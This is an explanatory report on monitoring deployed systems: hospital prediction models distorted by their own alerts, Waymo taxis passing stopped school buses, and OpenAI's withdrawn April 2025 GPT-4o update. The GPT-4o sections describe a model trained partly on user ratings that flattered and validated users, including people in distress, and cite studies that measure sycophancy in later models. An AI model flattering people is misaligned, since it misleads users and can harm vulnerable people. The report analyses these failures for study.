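Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a simulation to measure how much a reviewer would misjudge a model that had not been retrained. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was about 40% too low and the positive predictive value about 65% too low, even though the model's true accuracy had not changed.

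These results come from simulations. In a real hospital, the size of the effect depends on how often staff act on alerts and how well the treatment works, so the problem is worst for the models that help patients most. If staff ignore most alerts, as they may when there are 24 false alerts for every true one, the alerts barely change the data.

Some hospitals may already have trained a new model on data that an older one had influenced. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study fine-tuned version 2 on past patients' records and had used the original model for live alerts before switching. If the training records come from that period, some of their outcomes reflect treatment that the original model's alerts prompted.

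### Remedies and their costs

Every remedy starts with a log of each score, whether staff saw an alert, and what treatment they gave and when. A reviewer can then at least separate two explanations for falling accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if staff follow most of a model's recommendations, a drop may be a sign of success. If they seldom follow them, the model or the patients have probably changed. But *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* describes recording treatments in this way as often impractical, particularly in the UK, where most healthcare settings lack the digital systems for it.

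Ansari and colleagues warn that adding recorded treatments to the model as another predictor can make its predictions worse. Doctors treat patients who look ill, so treatment is associated with bad outcomes in past records. A model fitted to those records will raise a patient's predicted risk when treatment begins, even though the treatment has just lowered the actual risk.

The most direct way to learn what happens without alerts is to withhold them from some patients at random. In the example above, suppose the hospital withholds alerts for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients. About 30 of them will fall ill, which gives an estimate of the true risk, but alerts would have prevented 15 of those illnesses. With 100 patients, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, narrow enough to distinguish 30% from 15% but too wide to detect a true fall from 30% to 25%. Withholding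 alerts from 1,000 patients would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but would lead to 150 illnesses that alerts would have prevented.

The ethical objection to withholding alerts is strongest when alerts have become part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues note that patients without them may then face greater danger or receive less than their fair share of attention. But *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* argues that to update a model safely, hospitals need current data on care without it. Without such data, later patients bear the risk of a badly retrained model, and nobody asks for their consent either. That argument supports withholding alerts only if the hospital will use the results to update the model, and only for as many patients as the estimate requires.

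The objection is weaker where little depends on the alert. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers a program that advises doctors to skip a laboratory test when it can already predict the result with confidence. If doctors follow the advice, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The paper proposes choosing the cases for evaluation partly at random. If a hospital randomly withheld one in ten of these messages, it could count each resulting test ten times to represent the tests that doctors had skipped. Withholding a message usually means only that the patient has a blood test the doctor would have ordered anyway.

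A hospital can avoid the objection by collecting data before it turns the alerts on. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 while staff could not see its scores, as did Tuttle and colleagues, so nobody lost an alert they had come to rely on. A hospital can do this only once, and Wong and colleagues, who would have preferred to test both versions silently, could not because the hospitals already depended on alerts for patient care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly choosing which units or hospitals get a model. Such trials also show whether patients do better with the model, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

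Ansari and colleagues instead propose to correct the records by calculation. Their method estimates how much the alerts changed the share of all patients who fell ill, and then removes that effect:

true predictive value = recorded predictive value − (effect of the alerts ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the alerts prevented 150 illnesses among 10,000 patients, an effect of −1.5 percentage points. The model flagged 10% of patients, so the true predictive value is 15% − (−1.5% ÷ 10%), or 30%.

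A real hospital would not know that the alerts had prevented 150 illnesses, so it would have to estimate the figure from the effect of the treatment and the increase in its use. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 15 points, and alerts raise the share of patients treated from 2% to 12%, the alerts lower the average risk by 15% of 10%, or 1.5 points. An error in the estimated effect of treatment would make the result wrong too. A reviewer who thought that treatment lowered the risk by only 10 points would calculate a predictive value of 25%.

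That kind of error is likely, because doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, which makes treatment look less effective in hospital records than it is. Reviewers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but they cannot test whether they have measured all the important ones. The method also requires a model that makes one prediction per patient with a yes-or-no outcome, so hospitals cannot apply it directly to Epic's model, which makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Ansari and colleagues' results are in a preprint and come only from simulations in which they knew the right answer.

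A more ambitious option is a model that predicts the outcome under each treatment. For example, it could estimate a patient's risk at 30% without early treatment and 15% with it, and neither estimate would become wrong because the doctor acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach but note that it ideally needs data from randomised trials and otherwise depends on the same untestable assumption.

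Hospitals can also decide not to retrain. In all three of Vaid and colleagues' situations, models trained on data that earlier predictions had affected did worse than the original, which suggests leaving a working model alone without clear evidence of drift. But an old model will eventually stop matching the patients, and the recorded accuracy will be misleading even if nobody retrains. Balcarcel and colleagues consider ignoring the effects of treatment and hoping they are small the least desirable option.

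A hospital has the best options before it starts using a model. It can run the model for a few months without showing staff its alerts, keep the records from that period separate as a reference, and then turn the alerts on in a few units at a time, in random order. If the model is already in wide use and the stakes are low, the most reliable check is to withhold alerts from a small random group. If a missed alert could kill a patient, a causal correction based on trials of the treatment is easier to defend, despite its uncertainty.

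### Approval for changes in advance

In the US, retraining also raises a legal question for medical devices, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the version that the manufacturer submits, and retraining produces a different one. To address this, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes for the FDA to review together with the device. According to National Law Review, the FDA issued its first guidance on these plans for AI software on 4 December 2024 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025.

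Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned modifications, the manufacturer's methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission.

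A plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a model every six months if the new version predicts risk accurately in recent patients. In the example of the 1,000 flagged patients, the retrained model would pass this test because its predicted risk of 15% matches the rate in recent records, while the original would fail because it predicts 30%. The manufacturer could follow its plan exactly and replace a model that prevents 150 illnesses with one that prevents none.

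To avoid this, the validation part of the plan has to specify which patients the manufacturer will use for the test and whether alerts had affected their care. It could require records from a silent trial or a random group without alerts, and it could require the manufacturer to roll back the new version if it stops flagging patients whom doctors had been treating successfully. These conditions should be set before the FDA approves the plan, because the agency does not review each covered change again.

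Balcarcel and colleagues argue that approval before use is not enough for models that keep changing, and call for real-time audits, surveillance after release and mandatory periodic recalibration. They also criticise TRIPOD+AI, a widely used guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, because it does not require researchers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance. Their case for surveillance is strong, but a duty to recalibrate would need the same safeguard as a change control plan. A hospital that recalibrated on treated patients could comply and still halve the predicted risk of the patients who most needed an alert.

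## Waymo's driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Reviewers of driverless cars often have clearer evidence than reviewers of hospital alerts, who cannot observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the alert. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop signs out, and a video usually shows whether they did. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the Austin school district ticketed Waymo's driverless taxis 25 times between August 2025 and early March 2026 for illegally passing its buses. None of the taxis hit a child in these incidents. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued.

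### What the cars record and who can see it

Waymo owns its taxis and holds their logs. A letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives a good idea of what they contain. On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) told Waymo to supply video of each school-bus incident, covering at least 30 seconds before and after the possible violation. Waymo also had to provide a reconstruction showing the path the car had planned, the paths it had predicted for other road users, and their speeds. NHTSA also wanted video of any remote assistance, in which an employee elsewhere answers a question from the car.

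With such records, an investigator can tell whether a car failed to detect a stop sign or detected it and drove on. A school district has only its own footage unless the company shares more or a court orders it to. NHTSA has the legal authority to demand the records, and a company that refuses faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

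Under Standing General Order 2021-01, NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). But passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, and NHTSA's letter treats such incidents as a separate group that companies may not have to report under the order. The regulator therefore had to ask for them.

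### From the first violations to the recall query

In the US, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect, together with a remedy. The remedy can be a software update, and the cars can stay on the road. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the company had finished updating them more than three weeks before it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The filing put Waymo's explanation of the fault on the public record, so that NHTSA could later check the repair against it. Waymo had already used the procedure in May 2025, when it recalled older software in 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

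The main events were:

- 19 August 2025: The school year began in Austin. By 14 November, bus cameras had filmed 19 violations by Waymo taxis, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.
- 22 September: A Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. A local television station, WXIA, broadcast a video of it that month, Michigan Public (2025) reported.
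- 17 October: NHTSA opened an inquiry because of the Atlanta video, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records. Waymo said that it had already made some software fixes and that more were coming, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*
- 5 to 17 November: Waymo installed the update that it later named as the recall remedy.
- 20 November: In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025), the school district, counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. It demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused.
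- 24 November: Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had paused at those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later.
- 1 December: A Waymo taxi passed an Austin bus whose signals had been on for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. This is the earliest publicly reported violation after the update had reached every car.
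- 10 December: Waymo filed the recall.
- 11, 13 and 19 December, and 12 January 2026: Austin recorded four more violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district also reported an incident on 14 January.
- 23 January: The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, announced its own investigation, KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports.
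- 6 November 2026: NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based on NHTSA's filing.

By mid-November 2026, neither agency had announced a conclusion. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

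### Who found the failures

Waymo told NHTSA that it had identified the first case through its own monitoring of cars in service. In that case, on 22 September, a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found a cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. Every car had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case, which is much faster than the repairs at Two Sigma or in Michigan. But it is unclear from Waymo's account whether the engineers began investigating before or after the Atlanta video and NHTSA's inquiry.

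Austin's school district had an independent source of evidence because all 519 of its buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out possible violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol filter them, and the district's police decide whether to issue a ticket. Even so, FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district began looking into Waymo only after the Atlanta case. The district's bus drivers had not reported the taxis.

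The district mailed the tickets to Waymo as the registered owner. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that Waymo paid each one on time and so must have known what its cars were doing. Someone at the company presumably did know, but whoever paid the tickets may not have told the engineers. Knight Capital's staff similarly received 97 e-mails naming the faulty function, and nobody acted on them.

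A bus camera is valuable because it does not depend on the taxi's perception. If the taxi's software wrongly classifies a bus's flashing lights as off, an automatic search of the logs for taxis that passed buses with flashing lights will miss the case, but the camera will still record it. The camera cannot show why the taxi moved, so investigators also need the taxi's log.

Most of the failures NHTSA knows about may have happened outside Austin. NHTSA says a majority of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, but the total is hidden in the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's earlier violations, at least 20 others must have followed the update. Austin had issued only six tickets for that period by early March, so the rest would have come from other cities, later months or Waymo's own records.

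NHTSA's letter also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident. The answers could help estimate how many violations nobody filmed. Suppose cameras in Austin recorded 20 violations and Waymo's monitoring had independently found 12 of them, or 60%. If the same monitoring found 30 violations in cities without bus cameras, the true number there would be about 50. This assumes Waymo's monitoring works equally well in both places, which is doubtful if the buses or streets differ.

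### Why violations continued after the update

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new software sometimes treated a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the taxi out of the way. The November update made waiting for the bus a higher priority than clearing its path.

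This explanation covers only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin counted 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven had no known link to the fault. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the faulty release, though a later Reuters report gives six. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo explained the Atlanta video differently, saying the taxi could not see the bus's lights or stop sign.

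The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a human error in the violation on 12 January. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Because a person in the loop gave the wrong answer, the November update could not have prevented the violation. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and the report does not explain the assistant's mistake.

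A fix can fail because engineers misidentified the root cause, left some situations out of their tests, or repaired only one variant of the problem. The evidence best supports the third explanation. Waymo corrected one of the ways in which its taxis passed stopped school buses, but at least one other remained.

Gaps in testing may have contributed. In early December, after the update, Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven of the district's buses, which it said involved collecting data on various light patterns and conditions. The company evidently wanted more data on how buses signal, but this does not establish that missing data caused any particular violation.

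There is little evidence that Waymo misdiagnosed the 12 cases it linked to the fault, but there is no public, independent confirmation of its diagnosis either. In its recall query, NHTSA will examine what caused the later incidents.

In five of Austin's 19 violations, some or all of the taxis may still have had the old software. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November and finished on 17 November, after the last of the five. The district complained that these violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said the updates were in place. It had good reason to feel misled, but a reviewer would need to know which version each taxi was running before counting these violations as evidence against the update.

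### How much driving shows that a fix worked

If a failure occurs at an average rate of r per mile, and each occurrence is independent of the others, then:

chance of no failure in m miles = e^(−r × m)

This chance falls to 5% when r × m is about 3. So, as with a random sample, dividing three by the old rate gives the amount of trouble-free driving needed to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen.

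The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came within 51 days. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 14.6 million miles in that time. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles. About 3.6 million miles without another citation, or less than two weeks of driving, would show that the old rate no longer applied. Showing that the rate had fallen by at least 90% would take about 36 million miles without a citation, or 18 weeks.

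The violation on 1 December came two weeks, and about 4 million miles of driving, after Waymo finished the update. A reviewer who had checked the day before could correctly have concluded that violations had become less frequent, but not that they had stopped.

The Austin school district recorded 19 violations in the 13 weeks to 17 November and issued tickets for six more in the next 16 weeks, so the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.4. If the true rate had stayed the same, the chance of so few later violations would be below 1%, even after excluding three weeks for school holidays. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" is reasonable, but six violations are still too many after a fix that was supposed to solve the problem.

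NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update is consistent with this. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the recall query opened almost a year after the repair, so there could have been more incidents afterward even if the rate was lower.

Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, because a taxi can drive all night without meeting a school bus. The number of encounters with stopped buses is a better measure, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car. Waymo's chief safety officer told a local station that its taxis safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Education Week. If there are 3,000 encounters a week and the fault affects one in 10,000, it would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten school weeks, to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Driving during the summer holidays would add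 almost no encounters to that total.

In November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). At the previous winter's rate, Austin alone would have issued about nine tickets over the roughly 20 school weeks in that period. If the district's cameras kept running and Waymo did not reduce its service there, the lack of tickets is strong evidence that its taxis improved further in Austin. It is much weaker evidence about cities where buses have no cameras, since violations there can easily go unticketed.

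### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's main argument for keeping its taxis on the road is that they crash less than human drivers. In December 2025, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported Waymo's figures, measured against human benchmarks, as 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. Waymo has also claimed 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, about the same reduction. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said its taxis also performed better than people around school buses after the November update.

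Human drivers set a low standard. Austin's police have issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing school buses. On 12 January, four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo taxi waited, and a fifth followed the taxi past it. Waymo said that a fully attentive human would have hit the child in the Santa Monica crash at about 14 mph, considerably faster than its taxi did. The district's demand that Waymo suspend service for eight hours a day faces a serious objection, because if Waymo's figures are right, the suspension could have moved passengers into more dangerous cars.

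However, the figures are Waymo's own. The comparison is fair only if the human benchmark covers similar roads and allows for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo's claim about school buses has less support. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report does not give that rate or the rate for Waymo's taxis.

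Waymo's crash figures show little about a specific fault, even if they are all correct. A taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not affect the crash rate, so Austin's 25 tickets do not appear in it. One collision would barely change it. Suppose human drivers would injure 120 pedestrians over some distance and Waymo's taxis injure 10, which is 92% fewer. If a taxi also hit a child beside a school bus, the total would rise to 11, which is still 91% fewer.

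Pickford compared Waymo with individual drivers instead. He told FOX 7 that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket, whereas Waymo received more than 20. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault can affect every taxi in the fleet until engineers correct it.

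To decide whether the taxis should run during school-bus hours, the district would need to know how many times per thousand encounters Waymo's taxis pass a stopped bus, and how many times human drivers do. Waymo could calculate its own rate from its logs if it checked them against bus footage. The bus cameras could help establish the human rate if someone also counted the drivers who stopped.

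## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it praised and agreed with people too readily. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It is harder to recognize than a taxi passing a stopped school bus, because a flattering reply can look helpful and may please the person who gets it. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and its sycophancy was partly caused by a training signal based on users' own ratings. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

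OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained the training, the tests and the decision to release. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

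### How OpenAI updates a model in use

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further in two stages. They first fine-tune it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

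The score combines several reward signals, which can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.

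Before a release, OpenAI tests the model on fixed sets of prompts, called offline evaluations, and experienced staff talk to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". It also runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. In April 2025, the version that did best in the A/B test, which staff called HH, became the update.

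### How users' ratings came to favour flattery

The update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

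A small example shows how an added reward can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. One answer explains why the plan will probably lose money, and the other calls it brilliant. If the ratings have weight w, then:

combined score = (1 − w) × primary score + w × ratings score

| Answer | Primary score | Ratings score | Combined, w = 20% | Combined, w = 40% |
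|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer gets the higher combined score, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher.

Testing each change separately can miss this. With a 20% weight on ratings, the honest answer stays ahead by 0.08. Suppose another change, such as new training data, cuts the honest answer's lead on the primary signal from 0.20 to 0.08. The honest answer also stays ahead if that is the only change. With both changes, it gains 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 from the primary signal but loses 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 on ratings, so the flattering answer wins. OpenAI similarly said that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

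The ratings were the kind of feedback from use that after-the-fact review is supposed to provide. Users judged the model's answers, and OpenAI used those judgements to change the model. But a thumbs-up shows only that a reply pleased someone at the time. It may take a year to find out whether the business plan was any good, and few people will go back to correct their rating. More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, as with hospital models retrained on altered outcomes.

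An experiment on advice about personal conflicts suggests that users' approval can be misleading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers as better than a less sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. Its answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may partly explain why participants were less willing to make amends. A company that trained a model on such ratings would reward worse advice.

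### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI's checks gave mostly favourable results, but none of them measured sycophancy:

| Check | Result for the update | What the check left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | High scores | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked it and returned more often | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |
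| Conversations with staff | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" | How common or serious the problem was |

The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward signal. Its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn approval should do well on those.

As with Waymo's crash figures, a good average can hide a serious problem. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations after August 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include only about 70 such people, so a new version could harm all of them without noticeably changing the average rating.

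Accounts of the staff check differ. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally and nobody recorded it as a test result. Either way, people at OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong before the release.

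OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The main evidence against release was the testers' impressions, which were not quantified. OpenAI could block a launch over certain safety risks but had no equally formal process for problems with a model's personality. It also had a commercial reason to trust the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and that users were more likely to return to HH.

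OpenAI could have investigated the testers' concern by giving the old and new versions the same 200 bad plans and false claims and counting how often each one agreed. Such a test would have helped because testers' impressions can be wrong, and a company can't practically stop every release that makes someone uneasy. Researchers already had methods for this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work that used automatically generated tests and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

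### Release, complaints and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. To reduce the flattery quickly, the company changed the system prompt late that night, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and should reach paying users later that day.

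OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and about two more to repair it, whereas Michigan's agency took 22 months to stop its automatic fraud findings. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI said the update had sometimes fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes any attempt to find the worst conversations or warn the people who had them.

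The version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, also had a sycophancy problem. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but later acknowledged that such instructions affect a model's answers less than further training does. A version of GPT-4o remained the default until August, so users waited more than four months from GG's release for a replacement that OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic.

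In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a different kind of warning in e-mails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the staff who investigated conversations were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress.

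Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of the cases occurred outside the few days when HH was in use. A collection of cases also cannot show how common such crises are or how far the chatbot caused them.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to explain small updates and their known limitations, to try an early test phase with volunteers, and to let users choose among several personalities.

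The clearest evidence of progress is on testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model that August, reported sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main version on prompts that resembled real conversations. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies was 69% lower with GPT-5 among free users and 75% among paying users.

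OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that method detects. The A/B results are better evidence because they came from a random sample of replies to real users, although OpenAI called them preliminary.

OpenAI has also published more about its smaller updates. On 3 October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that the change had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI compared the new version with the one from 15 August and added tests for problems such as emotional reliance. But it published the addendum 24 days after the update, so users and outside researchers could not see those results beforehand.

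There is much less public evidence that testers' judgement now carries more weight. The best-documented case is a minor one, in which OpenAI's models started mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. A safety researcher who had noticed the words asked for a check, which found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and did not learn the cause until after it released GPT-5.4 the following year.

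The cause was another reward signal. OpenAI had introduced the choice of personalities it promised after the GPT-4o failure, and the reward for training the "Nerdy" one tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to answers without that personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training examples.

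OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before engineers found the cause. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. Staff observations led OpenAI to investigate and partly fix the problem, but not to block a release. That was a sensible response to a harmless quirk, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if testers disliked a more harmful trait that users enjoyed.

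The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

### Flattery in later models

Independent studies support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but they also suggest that it was still somewhat sycophantic. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an AI model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants graded every reply from GPT-4o or GPT-5 for praise, encouragement of delusions and other behaviours, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

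In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 on harmful behaviours overall. The average sycophancy score per reply was about 53% lower for GPT-5, at 0.78 compared with 1.66 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a larger reduction of 69–75%, but the measures differ, and Kirgis and colleagues deliberately used difficult conversations. They found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. The study covered only 14 opening scenarios, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41.

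Kirgis and colleagues also tested both models through the application programming interface (API), which lets developers' programs send prompts directly. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviours was nearly twice as high through the API as in the chat interface. When they tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. If a company changes a model without changing its name, an outside review can be out of date by the time people read it.

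Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models on a subtler form of flattery. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault in a personal conflict. They then checked whether each chatbot validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's description of events. A further 1,000 conflicts, each told from both sides, showed whether it would tell both people that they were not at fault. Across 57,000 responses, the combined rates were:

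| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer app | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

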